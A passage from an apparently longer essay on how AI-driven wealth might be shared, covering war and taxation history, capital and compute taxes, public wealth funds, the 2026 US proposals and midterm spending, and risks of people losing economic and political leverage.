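In 1913, five years after the pension law, Britain still took fairly similar shares of income from rich and poor when all taxes are counted, according to estimates reproduced in *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015).

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
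| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

The big increases came during the two world wars, and the rich kept paying most of the first increase after that war ended. Scheve and Stasavage collected top income tax rates for 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and found the same pattern. Mass-mobilisation wars were associated with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reports that more than 2% of the population served in these wars. Scheve and Stasavage found no evidence that giving all men the vote raised the top rate. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* reports much the same for inheritance taxes.

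Their explanation is about fairness. Voters often accept that everyone should pay the same rate, but they are less willing to when the state has visibly favoured the rich. When a government sends poor men to the trenches while factory owners stay at home and profit, for example, people call for the "conscription of wealth". Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

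Scheve and Stasavage also checked whether inequality itself leads to higher taxes on the rich. Taxes did not tend to rise after inequality grew, although inequality tended to be lower after top tax rates went up. If that holds for AI, voters may tolerate great inequality for a long time unless they also come to think the state helped create it. People might argue, for instance, that AI companies trained their models on everyone's writing or got cheap electricity at other customers' expense. These grievances are real, but much weaker than those of families who lost sons in a war.

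The finding that the vote had no effect is less certain than the one about war. In one of the two main methods, the estimated effect of universal male suffrage is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be a fairly large increase. The chart of tax rates before and after suffrage covers only ten years on each side, which is too short to show a delay like the 24 years between Britain's Reform Act of 1884 and its pensions. Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, agrees that top rates did not jump right after any of the Reform Acts, but objects that Scheve and Stasavage ignore women's suffrage.

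The effect of war on taxes may also depend on whether a country is democratic. With the same method, mass mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about one percentage point in countries without competitive elections and by about 24 points in countries with them. The other method gives a much smaller difference, with rises of 11 points and 16 points respectively.

Other researchers question how war leads to higher taxes. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparisons between countries can't isolate why taxes rose, and looks instead at differences in war deaths between British localities. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, study up to 18 countries and conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. If they are right, mass war would be less likely to raise taxes on AI owners, who would have more resources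 than any elite before them.

War may no longer reduce inequality. Scheve and Stasavage note that railways made mass armies possible and that precision weapons have made them less useful. A country that fights with drones does not have millions of conscripts to compensate.

### Violent shocks and peaceful spending

The historian Walter Scheidel takes the argument about war further in *The Great Leveler*, which reviews inequality since the Stone Age and finds that only violent shocks have reduced it much. These shocks are mass-mobilisation war, revolution, the collapse of states, and plagues such as the Black Death. In the Stanford News interview *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, Scheidel says that reversing today's trend towards concentration may be nearly impossible.

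There is good evidence that violence reduced inequality in the twentieth century. In most Western countries, the share of income going to the very top fell more during the wars than afterwards, according to a review of Scheidel's book published by LSE (2018). If violence were the only remedy, nobody could predict when the gains would be shared, because that would depend on when the next catastrophe came.

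But inequality has also fallen in peacetime. In the estimates Acemoglu and Robinson use, the Gini coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901, before any mass war. That would be a very large decline, although historians dispute the data. South Korea and Taiwan suggest that the fear of a revolution can sometimes reduce inequality without an actual revolution.

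In *Findings* (2009), the economic historian Peter Lindert attributes most of the growth in taxes over the past two centuries to social spending rather than defence. His figures for Sweden, which Acemoglu and Robinson cite, show no redistribution before 1920 and a sharp rise after the country became a full democracy.

War explains this kind of redistribution poorly. Around 1980, social transfers were more than 26% of GDP in Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark, but less than 16% in North America and Japan. Denmark was neutral in the First World War and surrendered within hours in the Second, whereas the United States and Japan both mobilised millions of soldiers. In most rich countries, social transfers grew fastest after 1960, in peacetime.

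The right to vote doesn't fully explain when the gains spread. Germany introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, when its elected parliament had little power over the government. The United States had mass suffrage for white men a century before Social Security. A broader study, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013), found that democracy raises tax revenue but has no reliable effect on inequality. That finding fits poorly with the theory Acemoglu and Robinson proposed in 2000.

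Lindert can be right about social spending and Scheve and Stasavage about top tax rates, because the two are largely separate. Only a few people pay the top rate, while the large European welfare states rely heavily on taxes that almost everyone pays, such as payroll and sales taxes. How heavily governments taxed the rich seems to have depended on war, while their spending on everyone else depended on voting, growth and longer lives. If AI caused wages to shrink, a welfare state funded by payroll taxes would lose its funding. Governments would then have to tax capital, and in the past it has usually taken a war for them to do that.

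### Payments within weeks

The United States sent money to most of its households within weeks of the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, and President Trump signed it on March 27, 2020. It gave most adults $1,200 and added $500 per child. The first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later, and by early June the IRS had sent some 159 million payments worth about $267 billion. By comparison, people waited five months for their first payment after the British pension law of 1908, and more than four years for the first monthly pensions after the Social Security Act of 1935.

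The payments could go out quickly because the tax authority already had the incomes and bank details of most households, and the rule was simple enough that few people had to apply. People whose details it lacked, often the poorest, waited longer. Officials could use the same system now to pay everyone a share of the gains from AI, so administration need not add more than a few months to the wait.

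Agreement came quickly for reasons that may not apply to AI. The emergency was nobody's fault and threatened almost everyone at once, including business owners, who got hundreds of billions of dollars in loans and grants from the same law. The government also borrowed the money, so no group had to give up income and none had much reason to fight the payments. A tax on AI profits would have obvious losers, who could hire very good lawyers to fight it.

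The payments also stopped, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict for transfers made in a crisis. In 2021 Congress temporarily raised the tax credit for families with children and paid part of it monthly. Child poverty, on the measure that counts such benefits, fell to 5.2% that year. Congress let the increase expire, and with other pandemic aid also gone, the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

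A government could share some of the gains before passing any new taxes, because existing taxes bring in more as profits grow. In the country of five households, AI added $300,000 to profits. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would collect $63,000 of that. Split equally, this would give each household $12,600 and raise the median income from $50,000 to $62,600. Real companies would pay less, since they can deduct the cost of new data centres and move profits abroad. The government would still need a vote to pay the money out.

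### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 US midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

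The money came from two opposed camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Anthropic required that its money not be spent on elections.

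Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little from its spending.

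After that, the super PACs became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by a week before the general election only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's (2026) calculations from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

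Cryptocurrency companies, which spent about twice as much, did no better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the following morning. This is good evidence that money can't easily buy an election when voters care about the subject. But it was also a bad year for Republicans, who lost control of Congress, so some of these candidates would have lost anyway.

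The defeats may not last. The four largest builders of data centres planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, or about $170 million every two hours, so the industry could afford to spend far more on politics. Money can also buy influence without winning close races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) attributes the crypto industry's influence largely to politicians' fear of becoming its next target, and to gifts to safe incumbents who will remember them. A campaign against a technical clause in a tax bill would also meet less resistance than a campaign for data centres, which people can see and hear.

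So far these fights have been about regulation and data centres, and hardly at all about who gets the income. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed local AI data centres, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. People who oppose data centres don't necessarily want to tax AI companies and share out the money, and a majority for any particular way of sharing it is much harder to find. When Gallup asked Americans in late 2017 about a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 48% supported it and 52% opposed it. Most of the supporters wanted companies to pay for it, and fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. That poll was taken about five years before the release of ChatGPT, and opinion may have moved a good deal since.

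## Changing who owns the assets

Americans were almost evenly split on a basic income in 2017, but they may like shared ownership better. In a June 2026 survey that Fortune (2026) describes, about seven in ten said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. A stake in a company gains value as the company grows, and it can fund yearly payments to people without a new tax law. But a stake large enough to matter may take decades to build, and a later government can undo it.

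### Breaking up large companies

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it refined roughly 90% of American oil. Congress passed its first law against monopolies in 1890. An Ohio court ordered the company out of its national trust in 1892, and Rockefeller's lawyers rebuilt the group under New Jersey law. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the group into 34 companies. That was 41 years after the founding but less than five after the suit. By then, competitors had cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds.

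The telephone monopoly AT&T, which grew out of a company founded in 1877, lasted much longer. The federal government sued it in 1949, and the case ended in 1956 with the company intact, although AT&T had to license its existing patents free to almost any American firm. The government sued again in 1974. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984.

Recent lawsuits have taken about as long and achieved less. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and almost five years later a judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. A lawsuit to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp began in December 2020 and failed in November 2025.

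Even a successful break-up leaves the same people owning the assets. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the new companies, and Rockefeller, who held about a quarter, became much richer as the share prices rose. The public has to gain through competition, which can lower prices and remove monopoly profits but not the ordinary return on data centres and robots. That return would be most of the income in a fully automated economy, so someone with no wage and no shares would gain little from a break-up. Separating AI companies from search engines and social networks could do more good by weakening the companies' hold on information.

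### Taxing capital

According to Growiec and colleagues, if AI does every essential task, the only policies that will produce a lasting reduction in inequality are those that change who owns physical capital, including compute and robots, or who receives the income from it. The two policies that best meet this condition are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets, and a capital tax that funds a basic income. The basic income would have to rise with capital income, because a fixed payment would matter less every year.

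A little arithmetic gives an idea of the necessary size. Suppose nearly all income comes from capital, and the government takes a fraction *τ* of it and divides the money equally. Then

$$\text{Gini after} = (1-\tau) \times \text{Gini before}$$

Trammell and Patel suggested that full automation might raise the income Gini to about 0.95. Bringing it back to 0.42, the current US level before redistribution, would take a tax of 56% on all capital income. A public fund that owned 56% of all capital and paid out its income equally would have the same effect.

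Growiec and colleagues leave out how people would change their saving and investment in response to the taxes. Their result is good evidence about which taxes would still have something to tax, but it can't show how high the rates could go without doing too much harm to the economy. Albrecht's objection, that investors would build less and workers would earn less, still applies as long as many people depend on wages.

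A government can start collecting a capital tax within a year or two of passing it, but keeping the tax is harder. Twelve of the mostly rich countries in the OECD taxed people's total wealth in 1990, but only four still did in 2017. Many of the taxes had large exemptions and raised little money, and governments feared that the rich would leave.

International agreement could prevent capital flight, but it is slow and fragile. Countries began working on how to tax multinational companies in 2013, and in 2021 more than 130 agreed on a minimum rate of 15%. The first countries began charging it in 2024. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States, including the companies that own most of the world's AI compute, from the main rules.

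Data centres are harder to move than profits. Once a company has built one, it can't take the building or the power connection abroad, so the threat of capital flight is mainly a threat to build the next one elsewhere. Land can't be moved either, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But only about 5% of income comes from land and other natural resources.

### Taxing tokens and compute

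A token tax charges for the text that AI models process. A tax of $1 per million tokens on the 40 trillion that Fireworks handles each day would raise about $15 billion a year if use stayed the same. But use would fall, because many open models cost less than $1 per million tokens and the tax would more than double their price. The amount of text in a token also varies, so a company could lower its tax bill by using longer tokens. Taxing a percentage of the sale price would avoid that problem.

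Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first and then lose its effect, because software's share of income eventually falls to zero. A compute tax stays effective for longer because it applies to hardware, which remains scarce. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a yearly charge of $1,000 on each would have raised about $20 billion.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend nearly the opposite order for the next stage, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would first tax consumption, including AI services that households buy. They would exempt AI that businesses use in production, because taxing it discourages investment. For the same reason, they would mostly wait until later to tax compute and robots.

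The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different periods. A consumption tax reaches rich owners when they spend, but an owner who spends 1% of a fortune each year and reinvests the rest pays very little. As more income goes to such owners, governments would have to switch from taxing what people buy to taxing the machines. They would need to prepare early, because by then voters might be used to living on the revenue from the consumption tax.

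In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Growiec and colleagues discuss, Larsen and others propose that countries agree to limit the total production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find it harder to evade a permit than to hide profits, but the plan fails if a major country refuses to join. A tight limit would also keep AI services more expensive.

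### How much to take from AI that reinvests everything

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and use the output for their own purposes. The same mathematics applies if a few human owners, who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all their income. In either case, taxes on wages and consumption raise almost nothing, so the government has to decide how much of the capital stock to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

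Let *K* be the stock of AI capital and *g* the factor by which it would grow in a year without the tax. With a tax rate of *τ*,

$$\text{people receive } \tau gK, \qquad K_{\text{next year}} = (1-\tau)gK$$

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is

$$\tau^* = 1-\beta$$

where *β* is how much people value well-being next year compared with this year. A common estimate for *β* is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4%.

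Suppose the stock starts at 100 and would grow to 120 in a year. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2, while a 10% tax gives them 12 and leaves 108. After about 14 years, the lower tax brings in more each year. Society partly chooses how long people wait for a share here, and a person aged 80 would have good reason to prefer the higher rate.

The 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital, and in the example it takes nearly a quarter of the year's growth. The rate depends on how much people are assumed to value extra consumption as they get richer. With another standard assumption, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%. Their model treats humanity as a single consumer, so it can't be used to work out how to divide the money.

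### Alaska and Norway

Oil companies found Alaska's largest oil field in 1968. The following year the state sold drilling rights for $900 million and soon spent most of the money, which helped persuade voters to save part of the later revenue. They approved a permanent fund in 1976, and the state made the first deposit in 1977. It paid the first dividend, $1,000 for each eligible resident, in 1982.

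Alaskans therefore waited 14 years after the discovery for a dividend, but only five after the first deposit. Much of the wait before that deposit was for a pipeline, without which the oil was worth little. The fund held more than $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, or about $123,000 per resident.

Although the fund is old and popular, its dividend has not kept up with its gains. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but by 2025 that bought only about 30% as much. State politicians decide how much to pay each year. They began cutting the dividend in 2016, and since 2018 they have used a large part of the fund's earnings for the state budget.

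Norway made its first big oil find in 1969. Parliament created a fund in 1990, but the government needed the money for its budget and made no deposit until 1996. By about 2010, four decades after the find, the fund was worth more than a year of national output.

Norwegians got a share of the oil money before the fund's first deposit, which took 27 years. The state taxed oil profits heavily and had its own oil company from 1972, so oil revenue was paying for public services long before the fund existed. The fund pays nothing directly to individuals. The government spends about 3% of the fund's value each year, much of it on public services and pensions.

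Norway and Alaska had an advantage because their governments controlled the oil before any company pumped it, whereas AI companies already have shareholders. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the comparison with AI doesn't fit for this kind of reason. A government can still charge AI companies for things the public controls, such as radio frequencies and public land, but these are worth far less than the companies.

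### Building a fund by 2% a year

Suppose a law makes every company transfer 2% of its remaining private shares to a public fund each year. After *n* years the fund owns

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

of all shares. It holds a quarter after about 14 years and half after about 34. Progress slows because each transfer is 2% of a smaller private holding.

| Yearly transfer | Years to a quarter | Years to half | Years to 90% |
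|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 69 | 229 |
| 2% | 14 | 34 | 114 |
| 5% | 6 | 14 | 45 |

In the country of five households, property earned $420,000 a year after AI doubled output. If all of that came from company shares, a fund that owned a quarter of them would have $105,000 a year to divide, or $21,000 per household. The median household's income would rise from $50,000 to $71,000. If the fund owned half of the shares, that income would be $92,000, a little less than the $100,000 needed to keep pace with output. The fund would own enough shares to raise it to $100,000 after about 45 years.

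In 1975 the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that workers would control. A company that earned 10% of its value each year would issue new shares worth 2% of its value, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners fought the idea, and parliament passed only a much weaker version in 1983. A new government abolished it after the 1991 election. Because the transfers were slow, opponents had time to win an election before many workers had felt any benefit.

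A yearly transfer can also discourage investment. It costs shareholders the same as a 2% wealth tax, so if a company returns 10% a year, the fund takes about a fifth of the return. A single large transfer does less harm in theory, because it falls on investments people have already made. Korinek and Lockwood consider this impractical, since investors would fear that the government would do it again.

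### The American proposals of 2026

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to transfer stock in large AI companies to a sovereign wealth fund. AI companies with sales above $200 million a year would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, and the bill has rules against moving abroad to escape the tax. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

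That payment would require the fund to pay out 5% of its value every year. The bill forbids selling the stock, so the money would have to come from dividends. Large American companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value a year, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. At 1%, each person's share of the stock, worth about $20,000, would pay about $200 a year.

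OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth $42.6 billion. That is about $124 per American, which would pay about $6 a year at a 5% payout rate. OpenAI wants other labs to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had indicated it would. A 5% stake in all the companies in Sanders's estimate would pay each American about $100 a year at the same payout rate.

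President Trump likes the general idea, and told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) notes that people in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, and that some industry leaders hope sharing the wealth would improve AI's image.

Anthropic ties its boldest proposals to unemployment. Its June framework covers three cases, in which unemployment reaches 5%, 10% or an "unprecedented" level (Fortune, 2026). The company lists a permanent basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity as options only in the last case. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time. Waiting for evidence of lasting job losses avoids an expensive mistake if those losses never come, but a government that started a 2% fund at that point would need another 14 years to own a quarter of the shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also mentions taxes on "relevant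 companies", a higher capital gains tax and universal capital accounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The company calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

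| Proposal | Stake per person | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | About $20,000 in stock | Introduced in June, not passed |
| OpenAI's 5% | About $124 in stock | "Very preliminary" talks in July |
| Trump Accounts | $1,000 for children born 2025–2028 | In operation |
| SpaceX gift to Trump Accounts | Two shares per active account | Promised |
| Anthropic's framework | No amount | Options for unprecedented unemployment |

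Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Supporters can reintroduce it, and Republicans will no longer control Congress, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A stake like OpenAI's may also require its own law, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

### Governments as owners and regulators

A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it also has to regulate the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government's decisions on whether to limit a model's release would make or lose it money. Washington had already made such a decision when it delayed the release of GPT-5.6, only days before news of OpenAI's offer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Financial Express, fears that officials would care more about their investment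 than about the public interest.

Sanders's bill would give the public voting shares, which a seven-member commission would use to block harmful decisions, and Sanders considers this control essential. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stresses how much power the bill would give seven people. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress. A president with a friendly Congress could therefore gain great influence over AI companies and, through them, over search engines and assistants, which would replace one concentration of power over information with another.

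Non-voting shares would avoid most of this danger and pay the same dividends. Norway's fund does vote, but it is not allowed to hold more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares. Even with non-voting shares, the government would have a reason to protect the companies' profits, for example from competition that would lower prices.

### Giving people their own shares

Universal basic capital puts shares in people's own names or accounts, which makes them harder for a government to take back. Michael Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposes that large firms transfer part of their stock to a fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't help it avoid contributing.

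Growiec and colleagues warn that people must not be able to sell such shares or accumulate other people's. Russia had no such ban when, starting in October 1992, it gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs within months, often for less than $20, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would have prevented that, but such bans also stop people from using their stake in an emergency.

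Trump Accounts, which opened in July 2026, are the closest existing example. All American citizens under 18 are eligible, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026), but the government contributes $1,000 only for children born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market. Children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18, which is 2043 for the oldest children who receive the $1,000.

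Families can add up to $5,000 a year, which largely defeats the purpose of equal shares. If the funds return 7% a year after inflation, the $1,000 alone grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. A child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year ends up with about $173,000. Adults without children get nothing.

AI owners have started to give shares to these accounts. New Treasury rules let rich people donate stock in their own companies through a charity (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged two million shares worth $300 million, or $150 each. SpaceX and Elon Musk then promised two shares for every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). At the same share price, that is $300 per child. The Treasury secretary said a founder of Anthropic will also make a large gift (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic founder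 to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*).

EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that the White House counted almost 70 million accounts in early October. If all of them qualified, the SpaceX gift would be worth about $21 billion. The gift provides real ownership faster than any law could have. But families generally can't refuse the shares or sell them for years, so Almazora (2026) warns in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* that many children will have a lot of money in one company. Their parents may also become less willing to support taxes on SpaceX, which owns X and the assistant Grok.

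### Promises to give away windfalls

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed it in 2020. The promise costs a company little to make while enormous profits seem unlikely, but it would still bind the company if those profits came.

*The Windfall Clause* gives an example in which a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so payments start at a profit of $120 billion. A company with a profit of $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned, would give away about $11 billion. At $3 trillion it would give away about $370 billion, or $45 for each person in the world. On this schedule, companies would pay almost nothing until AI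 had already transformed the economy.

OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped the profits of its first investors at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. The company removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, before any investor had come near it. In return, the non-profit received about 26% of the shares. That stake may well be worth more than the old promise, but the people who stand to benefit had no say in the exchange. A company can also avoid a windfall clause by reinvesting its earnings so that it never reports a large profit.

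Founders can promise their own money too. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The giving could start soon after a stock market listing, but they would choose who receives the money.

### Countries with no AI companies

All of the American plans for public stakes would pay Americans. A country without AI companies can't demand their stock, and a tax on compute raises nothing where there are no data centres. Such countries can still tax the AI services their residents buy, as the European Union does by charging value-added tax on foreign digital subscriptions. This tax raises money from the first sale, although their own consumers will probably pay most of it.

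Such a country can also buy shares. Norway has no large AI company, but its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed stock, including large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. Few countries have that much to invest. A country with an income of $2,500 per person could invest 1% of it, or $25 each, every year. With a return of 7% after inflation, its fund would hold about $2,400 per person after 30 years. Spending 4% of that would give each person $94 a year. If AI raised the return to 15% a year throughout, the fund would hold about $10,900 per person and pay each about $435 a year.

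## When owners no longer need workers or voters

Most ways of sharing the gains need a government that will act against the wishes of some very rich people. Governments did this in the past partly because the rich needed everyone else to run their mills, pay taxes, fight wars and keep order. If AI and robots could do all of that, owners would no longer be under the same pressure to share, and sharing the gains might take even longer than the 139 years between Watt's patent and Britain's old-age pensions.

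Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI could weaken both reasons. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the same change as the end of mutual dependence between classes but presents it as a worst case that may well not happen.

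*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that relied on AI, so each would have a reason to replace a few more people. Everyone could still vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that institutions serve people mainly because they can't run without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

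### Workers and taxpayers

Software companies give their programmers free meals and laundry to stop them from leaving for a competitor. Governments also benefit from building schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine use this to answer the claim that teachers will keep their jobs because parents want a human in the classroom. Parents may well want one, but a government has less reason to pay for a child's education if it expects no return.

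Governments also pay for people who are not useful to them. Retired people mostly don't work or serve in armies, yet rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions. Retirees' votes are clearly part of the reason. But workers who expect to retire also support pensions, and governments still need those workers. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody was economically useful.

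Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil does in those countries, a government would have less to lose by neglecting everyone else. By this measure, the rich democracies still depend heavily on ordinary people, and Norway shows that a high figure doesn't have to lead to neglect.

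Carvalho worries that there would be little left to tax. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, so the government can tax the profit, the wages and the purchases. If the family switched the factory to making robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The government could still tax the factory and the land, but only if it could make the family pay.

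### Soldiers, police and officials

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their own judgement in applying a harsh law. A government with automated forces and offices would have much less to fear from soldiers, police or officials.

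Some evidence suggests that AI already helps governments control unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and others on China, where local governments responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and the purchases reduced unrest. But such systems only identify people for the police, who still have to make the arrests.

In the earlier example of a threatened revolt, the poor had 30 of a country's 100 units of output and could get 50 by revolting. If automated policing raises the share of output that a revolt destroys from half to four-fifths, they would get only 20, less than they already have, so the rich no longer need to offer them anything. The threat would return if AI also pushed the income of the poor below 20. But the rich could then prevent a revolt by raising that income back to 20, which is still less than the 30 the poor started with.

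Weapons have both concentrated and spread power in the past. Drago and Laine repeat an argument about the ancient world from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and others. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. Drago and Laine expect cheap autonomous drones to help governments put down uprisings. That seems likely where one side owns the factories, though rebels can buy cheap drones too.

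### Voting without economic leverage

People can keep the vote after they lose their economic value. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and anyone checking the results would need more AI.

Voters would be in a stronger position if they obtained a large public stake in the assets while the economy still needed their work. They would then have an income and a legal claim to defend when their bargaining power ran out. If automation came first, they would have to ask for a stake when they had little to offer in return. Drago and Laine expect robots to develop more slowly than software, so office workers would probably lose their bargaining power well before electricians and soldiers did, which could leave some years to act.

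*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because people who had lost their incomes but could still vote might interrupt that progress. American voters were already rejecting data centres in 2026, before any mass unemployment.

### Oil and dictators

Oil states offer a partial test of the argument, because a government that gets its money from oil needs less from its people. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth or worse government. The version relevant here is that oil income helps dictatorships survive.

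Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. They also concluded that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant countries they studied had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect appears only after the 1970s. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars). Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or negotiated much better contracts, and the money began to go to rulers.

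From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference was fivefold when the threshold for counting as an oil producer was raised to $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also object that the 53 countries had no comparison group. These countries became slightly more democratic on average, but countries without oil became much more democratic.

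Andersen and Ross have the better argument, since oil money could hardly have kept rulers in power before they received it. But their result only partly applies to AI. AI profits now go mostly to companies, much as oil profits did before the 1970s, and a government would have to tax those companies or take them over before it could fund itself from their profits.

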